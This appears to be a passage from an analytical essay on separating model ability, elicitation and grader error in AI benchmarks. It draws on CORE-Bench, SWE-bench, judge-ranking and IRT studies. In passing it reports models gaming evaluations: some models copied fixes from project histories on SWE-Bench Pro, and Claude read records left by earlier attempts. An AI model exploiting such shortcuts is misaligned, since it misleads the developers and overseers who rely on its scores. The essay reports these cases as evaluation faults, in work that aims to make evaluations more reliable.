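The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% corresponds to 0, 73% to 1 and 88% to 2. Adding the three terms on this scale always gives a probability between 0 and 1.

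Suppose two developers each mark their own model with their own grader, on tasks of difficulty 0. Grader X passes 73% of model A's answers, and grader Y passes 62% of model B's, which is a log-odds of 0.5. These two explanations fit equally well:

| | Ability of A | Severity of X | Ability of B | Severity of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally severe graders | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Y is harsher | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

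A is better in the first row and B in the second. Raising a model's ability and its grader's severity by the same amount leaves every expected score unchanged, so more tasks wouldn't help tell the two rows apart.

A shared grader makes the comparison possible. If X also marks B and passes 82% of its answers, a log-odds of 1.5, then B is better than A by 0.5 and Y is harsher than X by 1. The graders don't all have to mark every model, as long as a chain of shared models connects them. If X marks A and B while Y marks B and C, then A and C can be compared through B.

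One constant is still undetermined, because each verdict depends only on the difference between ability and severity. Adding 1 to both abilities and both severities therefore leaves every pass rate the same. Testers usually set the average severity to zero by convention, so a grader with a severity of zero is as harsh as the panel's average. If every grader in the panel is far too lenient, the average severity is still zero, and the models' estimated abilities are too high.

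The statistical model also assumes that each grader is equally severe towards every AI model. Kim and colleagues found judges that favour their own developer's models, and such a judge would make those models look more able than they are.

### Ranking models and judges together

Asking judges to compare two answers, instead of marking each one, removes severity from the problem, because a judge who is equally harsh on both answers can still pick the better one. Judges may still differ in how well they notice differences in quality. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate this together with the models' quality:

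log-odds that judge k prefers model i to model j = γk(si − sj)

Here, s is a model's quality and γ is the judge's *discrimination*. If one model's s is higher by 0.5, a judge with γ = 2 prefers it 73% of the time and a judge with γ = 0.5 only 56% of the time. A judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random, so its votes hardly affect the ranking.

Xu and colleagues prove that the comparisons determine every quality and every γ, apart from the origin and scale. Adding a constant to all the qualities changes nothing, and neither does doubling them all while halving every γ. They fix the origin by setting the average quality to zero, and the scale by setting the average logarithm of γ to zero. They also require every γ to be positive, because flipping the sign of every quality and every γ would fit just as well. At least two models must differ in quality, and a chain of comparisons must connect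 all the models.

In simulations where these assumptions held, the method's 95% intervals contained the true quality about 95% of the time. The intervals from a standard ranking that treats all judges as equal contained it less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around a biased value.

The tests on real models differ in how much they prove. In one, Xu and colleagues used six weak judges and two strong ones, and weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference ranking came from applying the same weighted method to all the available data, so the test shows that the method needs less data to reach its own ranking but doesn't show whether that ranking is correct.

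A second test compared the rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena. With ten LLM judges and 20 older models, the rank correlation was 0.996 with weighting and 0.970 without. This is better evidence, although the unweighted ranking also nearly matched the human one. The weighted ranking put GPT-4 first and Claude-v1 second, as Xu and colleagues expected, but their estimated qualities differed by 0.003, and each estimate had a margin of about 0.21.

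Xu and colleagues caution that γ measures how strongly a judge agrees with the method's own ranking, not whether the judge is correct. The method also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If most judges favour long answers, the estimated quality will partly measure length, and a judge that ignores length will get a low γ. The perfect grader in the earlier example had the same problem.

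### Diagnosing a single judge

Zhu, who built the science answers with known verdicts, argues that learning about a judge itself requires either trusted labels or varied phrasings. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use varied phrasings first and then human ratings. They give a judge four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They then treat each version as a separate rater of the same answers.

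In their model, every answer has a hidden quality that is the same under all four versions. Each version has its own discrimination and its own thresholds, which are the levels of quality needed for each grade. Since the quality is fixed, any change in grades between versions must come from the wording.

Choi and colleagues calculate two figures without human ratings. *Prompt consistency* measures how much the spread in estimated quality among answers with the same grade changes from one version of the prompt to another. They accept a change of up to 10%. *Marginal reliability* is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't due to uncertainty in the estimates, and it should be at least 70%.

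None of the seven judges tested met both standards on every task. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded images, for example, its marginal reliability was above 90% on all six measures, but its prompt consistency figure was 100% or more. A tester who had tried only one wording would have missed the problem. More detailed instructions can help. When GPT-4o graded how natural chat replies sounded, they reduced the figure from 28% to 10%, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1%.

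Because a judge can make the same mistake under every wording, Choi and colleagues also compare its estimates of quality with those from human ratings. On a summarization test, the judges' estimates rose steadily with the human scores. On some image tasks, they levelled off or fell as the human scores rose, which suggests that the judges were measuring something other than what people had rated.

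Even this comparison can miss a judge that is too lenient overall. The method estimates quality once from the judge's grades and once from the humans' grades, each time assuming beforehand that the average quality is zero. If the judge grades every answer one grade too high, lower thresholds can fit those grades and leave the estimated qualities almost unchanged. The comparison uses only these qualities, so a tester would have to compare the grades themselves to detect the leniency.

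## Whether AI developers are in the test-taker's position

In CORE-Bench, a model reruns the code of published research papers and answers questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the researchers who run the benchmark, reports three scores that Claude Opus 4.5 got in late 2025. The model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, their standard scaffold, and 78% when Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran it with Claude Code. Carlini had also noticed grading errors, so the researchers checked the model's answers by hand. They regraded eight as correct and dropped a task whose dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%.

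It looks as if better elicitation was worth 36 points and better grading 17. But these figures depend on the order of the two fixes:

| | Original grading | Repaired grading |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 42% | unknown, about 42% to 61% |
| Claude Code | 78% | 95% |

The unknown score depends on how many of the eight regraded tasks the model had also solved with CORE-Agent. If it had solved none of them, repairing the grading first would have added nothing, and the scaffold would have added all 53 points. If it had solved all eight and the grader had rejected every one, the repair would have added 19 points and the scaffold 34.

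A single estimate requires an assumption about the grader's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts. With Claude Code, the grader accepted 78 of every 95 right answers, a sensitivity of about 0.81 (ignoring any false passes). If its sensitivity was the same with CORE-Agent, the model's true success rate there was 52%. Repairing the grading first would then have added 10 points, and changing the scaffold 43. The grading repair adds less in this order because CORE-Agent produces fewer right answers for the grader to reject. This estimate may still overstate the effect of grading. According to the researchers, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code often used a correct method that they hadn't anticipated, so the grader may have rejected a larger share of its right answers than of CORE-Agent's.

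The data-collection benchmark of Zhang and colleagues is a more extreme case. The models' scores separated only when the testers both cut back the scaffold and graded against the true records, so whichever fix they tried first would have seemed worthless.

Nor does Claude Code have a fixed value that a developer could subtract from a score. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has results for four models with both scaffolds, before any regrading:

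| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

Each figure comes from one run of 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's loss is four tasks. Still, anyone who had tested only with CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse than its predecessor. The researchers weren't sure why the gap was so large for Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

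Later results make the 36-point difference look even less like a permanent property of the scaffold. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected further faults and tested the models on a revised set of 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a difference of only three tasks. Its successor, Opus 4.6, solved three more tasks with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. But GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with CORE-Agent and 94.9% with Codex. These results can't fill the gap in the first table, because ten of the tasks were new and CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task while Claude Code had 45 minutes. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

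The student's troubles came from four conditions together: she saw only her total mark, she was certain of her ability, she blamed the professor for disappointing marks, and she then studied less. Someone who sees only "42%" meets the first condition, but each of the four could be true or false of an AI developer.

### Developers can look at the answers

Besides the total, developers can usually see the result on each task, the answer, and the *transcript*, a record of every step the model took. It is as if the student got her assignment back with the professor's ticks and crosses on it.

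The results for individual tasks are already informative, because they can show differences between scaffolds that the total scores don't. On the revised CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

Transcripts help explain such differences. Nadgir and colleagues had a language model sort 56 failures by cause. In 17, the tested model ran out of time, and in 18, mostly with CORE-Agent, it computed or reported the wrong quantity. Only three came from rounding or answer format, so strict grading could explain few of the failures that remained after the repairs. The transcripts also show that a scaffold can change what a model does. Opus 4.5 read results off an image of a figure in 62% of its runs with CORE-Agent but in only 3% with Claude Code. Reading from the image often failed when the model resorted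 to it after giving up on the original code.

However, even a careful reader of one transcript can't always separate ability from elicitation. A wrong calculation looks like a lack of ability even when the model could have solved the task with a different scaffold. Opus 4.5 would have solved all 39 tasks with the best of three scaffolds for each, so none of its failures showed that a task was beyond it.

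In practice, people read few of these records. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, observe that most current benchmarks for AI agents report only whether each task passed or failed. They think this is because analysing transcripts properly takes time and money, and there is no penalty for not doing it. A single run can contain thousands of actions. Developers can have language models search the transcripts, but then they need to check those models' verdicts against people's, so they again have to measure a grader's accuracy.

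So developers can mostly avoid the student's first handicap, at least when they run the tests themselves. People who read a leaderboard can avoid it only if the testers publish the transcripts. Testers have begun to do this for some leaderboards, including those of SWE-Bench Pro and CORE-Bench.

### A task that no attempt passes

Unlike the overconfident student, who never revised her opinion of herself, developers revise their opinions of their models all the time because they keep testing new models on new tasks. But a rule of thumb about which results to trust can also introduce a fixed belief.

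Anthropic gives one such rule. If a leading model never passes a task over many trials, such as 100, this is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". The company advises developers to check the task description and the grader when this happens.

A model that could solve the task on one try in 20 would have only a 0.6% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so 100 failures make that explanation unlikely. But a broken task and one that is too hard for the model both give zero passes, however many trials there are. The probability that the task is broken therefore depends on how common each kind of task is on that benchmark.

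Suppose a tenth of the tasks are broken. If only 2% are too hard for the model, five out of six tasks with no passes are broken. The rule works well in that case. If 40% are too hard, only one in five tasks with no passes is broken. The rule makes sense for everyday work that the model normally does well, but not for a benchmark of open research problems.

Real audits also differ in how often they find the benchmark at fault. Ansari and colleagues found that almost none of the physics failures they examined were the model's fault. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3 had struggled with. They found no serious flaw in 56, so dismissing all 138 as broken would have been wrong in about two in five cases.

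The rule is harmless if developers use it only to choose which tasks to inspect, but dangerous if they delete those tasks without inspecting them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which a model reliably solves 50, 40 are too hard for it and 10 are broken. Its true success rate on the valid tasks is 50 out of 90, or 56%. If a developer who thinks the model can do almost anything deletes every task with no passes, the model scores 100% on the rest. That score fits the developer's belief, just as the student's marks eventually fitted hers, because the developer has removed the evidence against it.

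Developers can test the belief instead. Anthropic recommends writing a *reference solution*, an answer known to work, and confirming that it passes. This shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one right answer, but the grader may still reject others. In SWE-bench, for example, the original programmers' fix passes every test, including those that reject other correct fixes.

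A pass by a stronger model isn't conclusive either, because the model may have seen the solution in training, as GPT-5.2 apparently had. The best check is for a person to read the failed attempts and decide whether they meet the task description.

### The bias from checking only failures

The natural response to a disappointing score is to read the answers marked wrong. This finds real grading errors, but only those that lowered the score.

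Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. The grader passes 54 of these and also 4 of the 40 wrong ones:

| | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's verdicts | 54 | 4 | 58% |
| After people regrade the failures | 60 | 4 | 64% |
| After people regrade everything | 60 | 0 | 60% |

The original score was two points too low because the two kinds of error almost canceled. Regrading the failures removes only one kind, so the "corrected" score is four points too high. In general, perfect reviewers who look only at failures will turn the score into

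θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

which is never below the true success rate. The bias is small when almost all answers are right, because there are few wrong ones for the grader to pass.

Such an audit can also give one model a false lead over another. Suppose two models both have a true success rate of 60% and both score 58%. One developer is disappointed and regrades its model's failures, while the other accepts the result. The first model now leads by six points. The CORE-Bench leaderboard has this weakness, because it gives a manually validated score for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code but only automatic scores for all the other models, some of which might also gain from manual validation.

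In December 2025, the CORE-Bench researchers concentrated on the unsolved tasks and found grading errors in nine. For the later version, Nadgir and colleagues checked whether failed runs had in fact solved the task, whether successful runs had done the work, and whether a model could have found the answer without doing it. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, with four tasks having both. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which a model could guess from the order in which the plotting software normally assigns colors. With shortcuts like this, the grader correctly accepts the answer, but the answer is poor evidence that the model can reproduce a paper.

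Audits of failed and passing solutions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same benchmark. OpenAI's engineers examined failures on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that its tests rejected much correct work. METR (2026) examined passing solutions written by models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and found that project maintainers would reject about half of them. Both findings can be true, partly because the grader can reject correct work and accept incorrect work, and partly because maintainers ask for more than working code.

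The obvious remedy is to draw answers at random from both passes and failures. In one such audit, reported by VentureBeat, the company Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the solutions that an LLM judge considered correct and accepted 8.5% of those it considered wrong.

With those error rates, even a model that solved everything would be expected to score only 76%, yet OpenAI reports that the best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks. The judge may have been wrong, or 30 tasks may have been too few. The best scores may also have come partly from meeting the tests' unstated requirements in ways that have little to do with skill. For example, a copied solution passes even an unreasonably strict test, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports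 that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

If a random sample is too expensive, developers can at least check some passes alongside the failures, though a small sample may miss rare errors. In the example with 58 passes, reading 20 of them would miss all four false ones about 17% of the time. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of biology research, had experts rate 25 outputs chosen to cover the whole range of automatic scores. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with those scores.

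### Do developers blame the grader too much?

Checking only failures creates a bias even if no one is overconfident. To show that developers make the student's mistake, a researcher would have to record what developers believed about their model and grader before and after seeing a score, and check how accurate those beliefs were. No such study seems to exist. The experiments with paid subjects show that people can blame an outside factor too much, but those subjects couldn't inspect that factor, whereas developers can inspect their grader.

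In one of the few cases where evaluators have put their beliefs in writing, they seem to have erred in the other direction and trusted the benchmark too much. In 2025, Epoch AI said it was confident that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed, because project maintainers had accepted the original fixes and three people had checked each task. OpenAI's audit later found that at least 16.4% were flawed. That figure is a minimum because the audit left 362 of the 500 tasks unexamined.

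OpenAI was also too trusting at first. In February 2026 it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI could examine evidence about the grader and change its mind, which the student with her single mark couldn't do.

Someone may also start with failures to find real faults in a benchmark, rather than to make excuses. Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, in which a model acts as a customer service agent. They began with tasks that models passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. They then had language models judge the answers without seeing the original verdicts, and checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks.

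Excluding those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, where the score for each task is the estimated chance that a model passes it five times in a row. The evidence that the tasks were faulty comes from the manual check, and the size of the increase does not add to it. The two averages imply that the excluded tasks averaged about 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks with scores that low would have raised the average as much, even if nothing had been wrong with them.

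A higher score can also mislead developers. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a test of AI data analysts by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. A new model scored nine points higher than its predecessor, and he was about to report a real gain in ability, but he read the transcripts first. The new model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the software that ran the test. After he fixed the fault, most of the lead disappeared.

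The fault may have lowered only the old model's score, so the new model's score may have been accurate even though its lead over the old model was not. Someone who investigates only disappointing results would have missed the fault, because the new model's result was not disappointing. An overconfident developer is especially likely to miss such faults because she expects high scores.

Other faults make every score too high. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tests because it could read records left by earlier attempts. τ-Bench at one time counted empty responses as successes. A developer who noticed only the faults that lowered her scores would come to think graders are harsher than they are.

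### Blaming the grader need not reduce effort

The student's spiral also requires her to study less once she thinks the professor is harsh. This is the weakest part of the comparison.

A student can't change how her professor grades, so the best she can do is adjust how much she studies. A developer who thinks a grader is too strict can often change it. This makes the score more accurate if the grader was too strict, and if it wasn't, she may discover her mistake when she reads the answers. The 2018 model leaves out this way of correcting a mistake because it assumes that the outside factor, here the grader, stays constant.

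Repairs can go wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes faults in the software its team used to check benchmarks. The original program could read only 44% of one model's answers to a set of questions about common misconceptions, and counted the rest as wrong. On a later run, the model got a perfect score because the right options were always listed first and even a slight preference for early options earned credit. The team also introduced a new bug while fixing an old one, and noticed it only after inspecting the model's probabilities for individual answers.

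Developers who use someone else's benchmark may not be able to change its grader, but they can stop using the benchmark, as OpenAI did twice. They are then like the student who moves to another professor. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq showed that such moves eventually correct her overconfidence if she has any doubt about her ability. Similarly, a model that scores below expectations on one benchmark after another becomes hard to defend.

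In the CORE-Bench case, the belief that 42% was too low a score for Opus 4.5 led to more effort. Somebody tried a better scaffold and also looked for grading errors. The belief was correct, and acting on it revealed two real problems. A developer with lower expectations might have accepted the score.

High expectations are also less harmful if ability and elicitation are *complements*, meaning that better models benefit more from extra effort. A developer who overrates a model then has a reason to put more work into testing it. In the version of the student's problem where marks depend on ability times effort, her two mistakes canceled out, and she studied exactly the right amount.

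The evidence for this is mixed. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets. On the original CORE-Bench, the two newer Claude models gained more from Claude Code than the two older ones did. In CAIS's tests, however, switching to Codex helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most, and on the revised CORE-Bench, Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 but not Opus 4.6. A scaffold's fit with a particular model seems to matter at least as much as the model's ability. A routine software update can also change elicitation. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the revised benchmark was about 40% higher with one version of Codex than with a later one, which ran fewer commands and wrote much less.

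Blaming the grader could still reduce effort if a developer decides that it caused all the remaining failures, because she would then have no reason to keep improving the model or the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, that would have meant giving up on the 56 difficult problems in which OpenAI's reviewers found no serious flaw, which make up more than a tenth of the benchmark.

Even then, the result would probably be stagnation instead of a spiral. The student has to study again for every assignment, so her marks fall as soon as she studies less. A developer who loses interest still has the scaffold she built before, so her score stays where it was and she has no new disappointment to blame on the grader. Her score could fall if the next model works badly with the old scaffold, as Opus 4.5 did with CORE-Agent. If she blamed the grader for that, she would be close to the student's position.

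### When the causes matter

Some decisions don't depend on why a score is high or low. A company choosing between two complete systems for reproducing research papers, each with its own model and scaffold, needs to know only which one does better, not how much of the lead comes from the model. If the same grader marks both with the same error rates, and J is above 0, the better system has the higher expected score. The same applies to a developer checking whether last week's change to a product made it worse.

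Error rates must be equal here, but they can differ in surprising ways. In some METR tasks, the instructions were to reach a threshold, but the grader required models to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better.

In *BixBench3*, Claude Opus 5 came seventh with a score of 0.406, largely because it formatted its outputs incorrectly in three tasks. In one, it renamed columns specified in the instructions, and the grader treated them as missing. With those three tasks excluded for every model, it came second with 0.455, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.458.

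The right ranking depends on what the output is for. If another program has to read the columns by name, the output is useless and the grader was right to reject it, but if a biologist reads the table herself, the new names may not matter. The second ranking also favors Opus 5 more than a neutral test would, because the testers chose the three tasks to exclude after seeing that it had done badly on them. Excluding another model's three worst tasks might have moved that model up instead.

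The causes matter much more when someone wants to say that a model *can't* do something. Because a score includes at least the right answers that the grader accepts, p is never less than q1·θ, and so

θ ≤ p / q1

If the grader's sensitivity is at least 0.75, a score of 3% means that the true success rate is at most 4%, apart from sampling noise. Without a known minimum sensitivity, the score puts no upper limit on the success rate, since the grader might be rejecting almost every right answer.

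Even a good estimate of the grader's sensitivity only limits what the model could score with the elicitation the testers used. Correcting Opus 4.5's 42% for an assumed sensitivity of 0.81 gives 52%, but the model got 95% with a different scaffold, 43 points above the corrected score. To call a capability absent, testers need evidence that the grader accepts right answers and that serious attempts at better elicitation have failed. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety, and a false claim that a dangerous capability is absent would be a particularly serious example.

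To support claims about progress over time, developers also need to partly separate model ability from elicitation effort and grader error. If they repair a grader between two models, part of the apparent progress comes from the repair. They can avoid this by regrading the old model's answers with the repaired grader, if they kept those answers. Some older elicitation is harder to recreate, because the scaffold or the websites it used may have changed.

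A developer deciding what to fix next needs to know what each change would do from where she is now, not each cause's "true share" of a past improvement. A repaired grader is usually easier to test than a new scaffold, because she can regrade answers she already has instead of running the model again. In the CORE-Bench case, regrading the saved CORE-Agent answers would have filled the empty cell in the first table without any new runs. It would also have shown whether grading errors had hidden any of the model's successes with that scaffold.
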